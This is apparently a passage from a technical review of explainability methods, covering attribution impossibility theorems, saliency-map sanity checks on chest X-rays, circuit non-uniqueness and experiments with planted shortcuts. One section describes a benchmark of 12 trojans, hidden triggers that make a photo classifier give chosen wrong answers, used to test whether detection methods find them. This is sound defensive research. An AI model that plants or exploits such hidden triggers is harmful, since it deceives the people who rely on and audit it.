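At x = 0.5, f is 0 and g is 1, so any prediction the viewer makes there will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. Someone who ignores the picture's content and always predicts 0.5, the middle of the range, is never wrong by more than 0.5. In the worst case, therefore, a viewer who knows the range predicts no better with the visualisation than without it.

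The proof builds such a pair for every unit that isn't constant. It works for neural networks in general and for more restricted functions, such as those that only rise. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the unavoidable error is still a quarter of the range. Prediction from the picture is guaranteed only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. A viewer who knows that the activation changes very slowly with the input can at least tell whether it is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. Adding the real images that activate the unit most doesn't help in general, because two functions can share their top ten images and still differ on images close to them.

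Under the theorem, a viewer can still read these images correctly, because a guess may happen to fit the unit, but the viewer cannot tell from the image whether it does.

### Attributions and guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a similar result for methods that give each input a share of the output. It covers SHAP and also Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. The theorem applies to every method with two properties:

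- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the reference inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up separate functions of the inputs, each input gets the share that it would get if its function were the whole model.

People often cite both properties as reasons to trust these methods, but completeness can hide how a model responds to small changes in an input. Suppose two credit models use only income, and an applicant earns 50,000 while the reference applicant earns 20,000. In model 1, the predicted chance of repayment is 40% at 20,000 and 70% at 50,000, and it keeps rising with income. In model 2, it also starts at 40%, but it rises to 80% at 40,000, falls to 70% at 50,000 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the method to attribute 30 percentage points to income in both models. If the applicant asks whether a slightly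 higher income would help, the right answer is yes for model 1 and no for model 2.

Conversely, two models can be identical for everyone earning around 50,000 but differ at 20,000, and income then gets a different share in each, although the applicant's situation is the same.

The theorem generalises this example. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours near the applicant, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p be the chance of recognising the first behaviour correctly and q the chance for the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

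p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to score higher. The proof requires some reference inputs to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to vary freely inside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

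Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took a near-zero Shapley value (the share that SHAP estimates) as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival in the trial. In general, even a value of zero does not justify that conclusion.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for a small enough change to an input. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's maps drop negative values and so don't add up to a difference in output. Being outside the theorem's scope is not evidence that Grad-CAM works.

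### An input that matters to the model and predicts nothing

The results so far concern what a picture shows about the model. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) examines what people conclude about the disease from such a picture. Its examples are simple enough for a reader to check every step by hand.

Suppose that an illness depends on how far a patient's blood pressure exceeds what is normal for their age. Call this excess y and the normal value d. The model receives the measured pressure, x₁ = y + d, and the normal value for the patient's age, x₂ = d. The best possible model subtracts one from the other:

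x₁ − x₂ = (y + d) − d = y

Four invented patients show the consequences.

| Patient | Excess y | Normal for age, x₂ | Measured, x₁ | Output, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, healthy | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Younger, ill | 20 | 120 | 140 | 20 |
| Older, healthy | 0 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Older, ill | 20 | 140 | 160 | 20 |

Half of the younger patients are ill, and so are half of the older ones, so age alone does not predict illness. But x₂ has a weight of −1, equal in size to that of x₁, and a gradient map would give both inputs the same importance. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor. It is not informative by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input.

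SHAP can produce a stranger picture, one that attributes the whole of an ill patient's raised score to the patient's youth. With the four patients as the reference group, the average output is 10, the average of x₁ is 140 and the average of x₂ is 130. For the younger patient who is ill, measured pressure gets a share of 140 − 140 = 0, and the age-related value gets −(120 − 130) = +10.

A blood pressure of 140 is high for someone of this patient's age, which a doctor can only tell from the two inputs together. The doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that being young is a risk factor or that the patient's blood pressure is nothing to worry about. A validator might object that the model discriminates by age, although its output is statistically unrelated to age. If the developer responded by removing the age-related input, the model could no longer tell the younger ill patient from the older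 healthy one, since both have a measured pressure of 140.

The attribution is faithful in one sense, because the formula contains x₂ and the output would change if x₂ alone changed. But the doctor wants to know what distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. The phrase "the model uses age" does not separate that question from whether the formula depends on x₂. No one could act on the chart either, because changing a patient's age would also change the measured pressure, and the output would stay the same.

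The usual check on an attribution, which is to remove the supposedly important input and see whether performance drops, doesn't catch this. If every patient gets the average value of 130 for x₂, the four outputs become −10, 10, 10 and 30, and the two patients in the middle are indistinguishable. Performance drops, so the attribution passes. Subtracting an internal feature from a network's activations has the same weakness. It can show that the output relies on the feature, but not that the feature has anything to do with the disease.

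Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a possible suppressor in images. In a chest X-ray, a model might use the brightness of an empty corner to correct for exposure. A saliency map would then highlight the corner, just as it would if the model had learned to recognise a hospital's label there. Relying on the label is a shortcut that may fail at other hospitals, whereas correcting for exposure probably makes the model more robust. A validator could distinguish the two in simple cases by checking whether the corner alone predicts the diagnosis, but this may not work if the corner is informative only in combination with something else.

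Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and common forms of SHAP all assign importance to suppressors. A few methods, such as PatternAttribution, correctly assign them none in simple linear examples, but have done less well on non-linear data. Choosing a simpler model does not help either, as Carriero and colleagues also argued. The model here is only a subtraction, but to read it correctly one still has to know how its inputs are related in the data.

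### Several correct accounts of one mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a network computes its output. A typical explanation consists of a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task on its own, and a role for each unit in it. Such an explanation is more ambitious than a heatmap, and one might expect only one to be correct.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about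 45,000 explanations in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, proposing two different algorithms and looking for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they swapped in values from other inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect fits between them.

This is a count rather than a general theorem, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

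How much this matters depends on the task. A developer who wants to predict or change what the model does can use any account that makes this possible, a position Méloux and colleagues consider defensible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that explanations should not be unique, because the same circuit can be described at different levels of detail. That is true, but Méloux and colleagues found contradictory accounts even at a fixed level of detail. Such contradictions make it awkward to justify a decision. If a hospital tells a patient that the score came from the edge of the lung, the patient's expert might find an equally valid circuit that relies on the chest drain.

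### Ways to get a guarantee back

Changing the assumptions behind these proofs can restore a guarantee. For example, if a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, SHAP and Integrated Gradients recover how the output responds to each input. If the inputs are also unrelated to one another, the suppressor problem disappears. Few medical data sets have unrelated inputs, however, and a bank cannot assume that its existing neural network is linear.

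Another option is to ask a narrower question and answer it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing an input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. They assume that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. One can then run the model on n randomly chosen changes and look for any movement. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is

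1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting over 90% of such effects takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for one watermark, but not for every possible combination of pixels in an X-ray. The method does not require access to the inside of the network.

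Interventions help with competing circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is switched off. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help to choose between them, because the two are the same size.

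Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1. This refutes the explanation "only B matters", which predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes "only A matters". Only the explanation that includes both units fits both results. In this example we know in advance which interventions to try, but in a large network finding them is the hard part. Until someone has found them, a report should say that either pathway would be enough.

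The type of intervention matters as well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. When he set 12 selected units to zero, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random units made almost no difference. But when he gave the selected units the values they had for other capital cities, almost nothing changed. The units supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any question of this type, so the first result alone could have been mistaken for good evidence that they carried the answer.

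Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should first state the problem an explanation is meant to solve, then define what counts as a correct answer, and only then design a method and test it on artificial data where the answer is known. At present, they argue, researchers often define importance as whatever the algorithm computes. They don't accept expert approval as a substitute for such tests, because a model may use real patterns that experts don't know about, and experts may be wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly proposes replacing vague terms like "meaningful feature" with properties that a test could refute.

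*The Dead Salmons* adds the statistical criterion that a finding should be stronger in the trained network than in copies with random weights. If b of B random copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does as well. In one demonstration, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, could tell whether a film review was positive well above chance, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised copies. Other proposals offer narrower guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to certify that a circuit stays the same when the set of example inputs changes slightly, which would show that the circuit is stable but not that it is correct.

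### Whether the worst case is the usual case

A worst-case theorem shows that a picture alone can't guarantee a conclusion, but it gives no error rate for networks trained in practice. Geirhos and colleagues concede this and consider the question open, although they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. They also discuss experiments in which people used feature visualisations to pick which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly, and did better than chance. The photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task easier than predicting an arbitrary activation.

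Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1, in which each unit of the last layer stands for a known class. They compared the activations that a class's visualisation caused in earlier layers with those caused by real photographs of that class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a visualisation of a cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity increased only in the last third. The network therefore processes the visualisation differently from real photographs through most of its layers, although both lead to the right output. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

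Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on ten networks trained on each of eight public data sets, one of them about credit approval. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. However, the image tests treated single pixels as the inputs, while a radiologist looks at whole regions. They are therefore weaker evidence about heatmaps than the tabular tests are about credit charts.

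Circuits are also non-unique in language models, though less dramatically than in the toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports structurally different small circuits for the same task. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected units on two-step riddles, copying in activations from the riddle's first step to try to make the model give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Copying all 12 changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been unsure of its answer and 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. He chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

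Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an audit's findings could depend on choices the analyst has to make. He searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. He varied seven such choices, including how to switch off a connection and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. Two analyses picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

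Part of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they were mainly in, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain information about the network, but two competent analysts would still contradict each other in more than a quarter of cases. The study covers one small model and one task, and nobody has repeated it on a medical or credit model.

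## Laboratory tests, including faults planted on purpose

Theory does not establish how often saliency maps and similar pictures mislead people in practice, so researchers have tried to find out in two ways. Some change the model or the image and check whether the picture changes as it should. Others plant a known fault in a model and check whether the picture helps anyone find it.

Hospital teams and outside reviewers increasingly look at saliency maps before a chest X-ray model goes into use, as Zain, Mahamud and colleagues note in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (2026). But a plausible map can accompany a wrong prediction.

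### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that needs no medical knowledge. The tester makes a saliency map with a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and makes a second map of the same image. If the two maps look alike, the method's output doesn't depend on what the network learned, so the method can't help a developer find a fault in the network.

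The researchers randomised the layers one after another, starting with the one nearest the output. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. The maps from the two guided methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that traces outlines without using a network or training data.

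Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the ranking of the pixels, with positive and negative values kept apart, had lost all correlation with the original almost at once. The reason is that the method multiplies gradients by pixel values (measured from a reference, usually black). Take a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where the two ones belong to the bird:

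| | Gradients | Gradient × pixel | Strength shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 3, −2, 4, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 4, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 1, 0 |
| Random network | −1, 5, −3, 2, −4 | 0, 0, −3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 2, 0 |

Both maps highlight only the bird, because black pixels always get zero. A viewer who sees only the strengths can't tell which network has learned anything.

In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the shape of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working model.

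A method that fails these checks has a serious problem, but passing them proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight check with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients now both passed. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different when the network was random. One likely explanation is that in an image with a single object, almost any method will highlight that object for almost any network.

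### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the weight check to medical images and added three further criteria. They trained networks on two public collections, one of 10,675 X-rays labelled for collapsed lungs and one of 14,863 labelled for pneumonia. They then asked four things of each saliency method:

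- Localisation: does the map match the area that experts marked better than an "average mask", a single picture that is the same for every patient?
- Randomisation: with random weights, does the map differ from the original at least as much as maps of two different patients differ from each other?
- Repeatability: do two networks of the same design, trained separately, give similar maps?
- Reproducibility: do two networks of different designs give similar maps?

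For the last two, a method needed a structural similarity above 0.5. This index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. It is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common.

| Method | Criteria passed, collapsed lung | Criteria passed, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | None | Randomisation |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) | None | Randomisation |
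| Integrated Gradients | None | None |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | None | Randomisation |
| Grad-CAM | Randomisation | Randomisation, repeatability, reproducibility |
| Guided backpropagation | Randomisation | Randomisation, repeatability |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Randomisation, repeatability | Randomisation, repeatability, reproducibility |
| XRAI (scores whole regions instead of pixels) | Localisation, repeatability | Localisation, repeatability, reproducibility |

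No method passed all four tests on either collection. Only XRAI located disease better than the average mask did, but it failed the randomisation check on both collections. XRAI's maps therefore looked the most convincing to someone who knew where the disease was, but they depended too little on what the network had learned.

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with networks trained specifically to mark disease. They scored localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map covers the marked area and little else. For collapsed lungs, the specialised network scored 0.404, XRAI 0.224, the average mask 0.142 and the worst method 0.024. They recommend training a model specifically to locate disease when that is the goal.

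Guided backpropagation failed the weight check in 2018 but passed it here on both collections, while plain gradients passed in 2018 but failed here on collapsed lungs. The two studies used different images and different standards. Chest X-rays resemble one another, so their maps probably do too, which would make the second study's standard easier to meet. A method that passes on photographs may therefore fail on a hospital's own model, so someone would have to repeat the check on that model.

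Only the randomisation criterion directly tests the link between map and model. If a network detects collapsed lungs from the chest drain, a faithful map would highlight the drain. Much of the drain may lie outside the area that the experts marked, so the map would score badly on localisation. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this. Two separately trained networks may also rely on different evidence, in which case their maps should differ.

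### Comparison with radiologists

Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so a saliency map shouldn't be expected to match one perfectly. For CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest X-rays, two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew a second set to show how closely humans match the reference. The study that introduced the collection then measured seven saliency methods against the same reference.

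Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower. On two findings, consolidation and atelectasis, it overlapped with the reference more than those radiologists did. It did worst when the abnormality was small, elongated or irregular.

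One of the ten findings was "support devices", a category that includes tubes. The network was excellent at detecting them (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of the map lay on a device in only about 36% of cases. This is worrying for a developer who hopes that a heatmap will expose a chest-drain shortcut, because the map usually peaked elsewhere even though the network was supposed to detect devices. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the poor localisation came from the saliency method and how much from the network, which might recognise a patient with a tube by other signs.

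The coarse grid behind these maps may be part of the problem. The Decoder reports that the team suspected errors came from enlarging the grid from 14 × 14 cells to about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, which makes each cell much wider than most tubes. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, concluded that saliency maps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions.

### Changing the prediction without changing the map

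A faithful map should change when, and only when, the model's reasons change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested both conditions by making small, computed changes to 191,229 chest X-rays. Some were meant to alter the prediction and others to alter the map. Two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

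The researchers summarised the results as the correlation between how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), a summary of the study, gives its range as −1 to 1. A value near 1 would mean that large changes in the prediction came with large changes in the map. The best of seven methods reached 0.25 when the changes targeted the prediction and 0.12 when they targeted the map.

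They also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor, without access to its internals. Its AUROC fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. A doctor who used the maps to judge whether the prototype was working normally would have had no warning.

The study shows that a map can stay the same when the model's output changes. Someone has to search for image changes that cause this, so the study doesn't show how often a new scanner or an ordinary blurred image would have the same effect.

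### Tests of newer models

Most of these studies used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute at each layer how much the representation of each patch should draw on every other patch. These amounts are called attention, and developers often display them as a heatmap.

The weight check has become a routine test for new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a transformer with built-in saliency maps and randomises its layers as the 2018 study did. The maps changed a great deal, which the paper takes as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, since the check only shows that the maps depend on the weights.

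Older methods can do badly on newer kinds of data. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans from a convolutional network, without knowing which model had produced them. Of these maps, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper reports better maps from its own model, a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice.

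Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, then examined how faithful the maps of this type of transformer are. They trained one to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested seven saliency methods on it. Their main test, deletion, removes the patches that a map ranks highest, then the next highest, in steps of 5%, and records how confident the model remains. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. Removing patches in random order provides a baseline.

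The result depended heavily on how a patch was removed. It can be painted black, or it can be blocked inside the transformer so that no information from it reaches the other patches.

| Order of removal | Area, patches painted black | Area, patches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout (combines attention and gradients across layers) | 0.346 | 0.336 |
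| HiResCAM (a Grad-CAM variant meant to be more faithful) | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the maps looked about as useless as a random order. The black was far outside the brightness range of real scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches turned black. With blocked patches, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were clearly better than random. A vendor could therefore make the same map look worthless or fairly good by choosing which test to use.

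The ranking of the methods changed with the test, as Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, but the same two methods were the best in nearly every version, and the differences between those two were smaller than the margins of error. For a hospital, the more useful finding may be that a map's appearance was a poor guide to the method's performance. In a malignant case they show, every method that explains a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet over the whole test set their areas ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. For scans without a lesion, the two best methods had similar scores but noticeably different maps.

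Plain attention maps fell in between, at 0.407 and 0.413. They are at a disadvantage because they are the same for every diagnosis. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses for a fair comparison, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random.

The study is limited to one task and 116 test scans, and its model was right only 57% of the time. Still, its results match those of an earlier test of medical transformers, in which Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also came out ahead. The situation has improved somewhat since 2020, because one can now find a method that passes a sensible faithfulness test on a given model. But one has to run the test, and a map can still be faithful to a model that performs badly.

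### A hospital tag, two stripes and a blur

In all of these experiments the researchers judged the maps. Whether the maps help people find faults is a separate question, which is hard to study with real models because nobody has a complete list of their faults. Researchers can solve this problem by planting a fault themselves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in models for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. The shortcuts were a pair of vertical stripes, a slight background blur that is very hard to see, and a small "MGH" tag of the kind a hospital might stamp on its images.

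To plant the tag in the hand model, they pasted it onto every training image of a child before puberty and onto no others. Then they checked that the model had really learned the shortcut. They took images without the tag that the model did not classify as pre-puberty, added the tag, and counted how many switched:

spurious score = (images that switch to the tagged class) / (images tested)

If 180 out of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and healthy if its scores for all three shortcuts and all classes were below 0.1. This tests reliance directly, without any picture of the model's internals, but one has to know about the tag to run it.

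They compared three types of explanation. The first type was saliency maps, made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The second was TCAV, with concepts that the researchers chose. The third was a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For the saliency maps they used structural similarity to calculate three reliability measures:

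| Measure | What it compares | Desirable value | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | The faulty model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that shows only the tag | High | 0.65–0.67 (guided backpropagation 0.81) | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and the healthy model's maps of an image without the tag | Low | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) |
| False alarm | The faulty and the healthy model's maps of a tagged image | Low | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) |

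(The figures are for the hand X-rays. In the blur column, "tag" in the descriptions stands for the blur.)

When the fault was a tag and the developer knew to try tagged images, the maps highlighted it. They failed to reveal the blur, even when the developer knew about it. They also raised false alarms, because the healthy model's maps often highlighted the tag too, although its predictions hardly depended on it. Guided backpropagation scored best on known tags and worst on false alarms, as one would expect from a method whose maps depend little on the model.

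The cause-for-concern measure is meant for a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a person. This conclusion is hard to draw from the numbers alone. By their own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is a weak similarity, so the maps of the faulty and healthy models did differ. But maps from two healthy models can differ just as much. In Arun and colleagues' repeatability test on collapsed lungs, the similarity between maps from separately trained networks ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. In any case, a real developer has no healthy model to use for comparison.

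TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it could not detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the researchers tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. A bar chart of such concepts could therefore look reassuring even for a model that relied on the tag.

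When the model was faulty, the list of influential training images for a tagged test image had more tagged images at the top, which helps someone who is looking for tags. But the share of images from the correct class, a common quality measure for these lists, also rose, so anyone who relied on it would have trusted the faulty model more.

### Two hundred people judge the models

The same team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median answers were:

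| Explanation shown | Healthy model, not told | Healthy model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led people who were unaware of the shortcut to clearly reject the faulty model, and only TCAV did so for people who knew about it. This is discouraging, since it is easier to look for a fault that one already suspects.

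SmoothGrad and TCAV did, however, make uninformed participants slightly more hesitant about the faulty model. With either method, participants gave it a median rating of 3 and the healthy model a 4, whereas without an explanation they gave both a 4. In a hospital, that difference could be enough to trigger a further test, or too small for anyone to act on. The influential training images lowered the healthy model's rating as well, so they seem to have made people warier in general.

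The participants were also not radiologists or validators, and a quarter of them were unfamiliar with machine learning. An experienced developer might have done better. But the task was easier than most medical ones, because anyone can see that a pair of stripes has nothing to do with a dog's breed.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations might contain evidence of the fault even if people don't notice it. They also showed that the earlier measures were weak. In an artificial example, these measures gave similar scores to ideal heatmaps, which highlighted exactly the right area, and to pure noise. The known-fault measure gave the ideal heatmaps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, while the cause-for-concern measure gave them 0.991 and 0.996.

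Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each type of planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 healthy networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which came from a faulty one, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.82 and the noise 0.51.

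The planted faults were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image:

| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The heatmaps revealed the fault even for images without the stripe. The classifier was right for 90% of clean images from the class that the researchers had tied to the stripe, and for 69% of clean images from other classes. A network that has learned to expect a stripe may produce heatmaps that differ slightly wherever a stripe could be.

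This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the fault, but weaker evidence that they help with unknown faults, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that had exactly the fault in question. A hospital that could produce 70 copies of its model with a known fault would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues conclude only that the information is often imperceptible to people and that researchers should develop ways to extract it. A tool that worked on a kind of fault absent from its training would be a much stronger answer to the 2022 study.

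### Hidden triggers

In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues built a benchmark by planting 12 trojans in a network that classifies photographs. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the image. The triggers were small patches, changes in the style of the whole image, or natural objects. The researchers tried 16 saliency and attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and the methods regularly failed to identify it.

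They also tested methods that compute an artificial image, as feature visualisation does. These have an advantage when the fault is unknown, because the user doesn't need an example of the trigger. In a competition the following year, entrants tried to help ordinary online workers recognise the triggers from such images. The entries set a record on the benchmark, but the organisers concluded that it was still hard to help people recognise triggers reliably.

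### Finding and removing a chest-drain shortcut

Language models can now do part of the inspection. Fel and colleagues, whose company, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, tried this with the chest-drain shortcut. The training data were 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so that a model could get every answer right from the drain alone. They left the RAD-DINO network unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it.

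To find the shortcut, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's internal representations and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. In one version of the experiment, the score was for whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and in the other, for whether it marked anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. They kept features that scored at least 8, which left 24 in the first version and 38 in the second. The second set included features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image's border, as well as drains.

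They used the selected features to sort 600 further X-rays into those with a high and those with a low score for the suspected shortcut. The average difference between the internal representations of the two groups gave them a direction v, much like a concept vector. They then trained the final layer again with a penalty for relying on it:

training loss = prediction error + λ × average of (∇s · v)²

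Here s is the model's score for a collapsed lung, ∇s is its gradient with respect to the representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TCAV measures the term in brackets. For a linear final layer, ∇s is the layer's weights. With v = (0.6, 0.8), changing the weights from (2, −1) to (2, −1.5) lowers the term from 0.4 to 0. The network still encodes the drain, but the score no longer responds to it. Other versions of the penalty use the other attribution formulas, and penalising several directions at once gave the best results.

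Several versions of the penalty raised accuracy in the worst patient group from 33.3% to at least the 56.0% that balanced training had achieved. So features that a language model had read and judged led to an actual improvement, which is more than most studies of visualisations can show. There are several reasons for caution, though:

- With 25 test patients per group, the 95% margin of error around 56% is about 19 percentage points, so the test can't show whether the penalty did better or worse than balanced training.
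- An accuracy of 56% on a yes-or-no question is close to a coin toss. The repaired model would still be useless for the group it served worst.
- The process depended on drain labels in two places. The 600 X-rays were balanced by whether the patient had a drain, and the researchers chose the settings by accuracy in the worst group, which they could only calculate with drain labels. A hospital that has such labels can also run the subgroup test directly.
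- The chest drain is one of the best-known shortcuts in medical AI. One version of the prompt named drains, and the other mentioned medical equipment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would find a fault that nobody had thought of.

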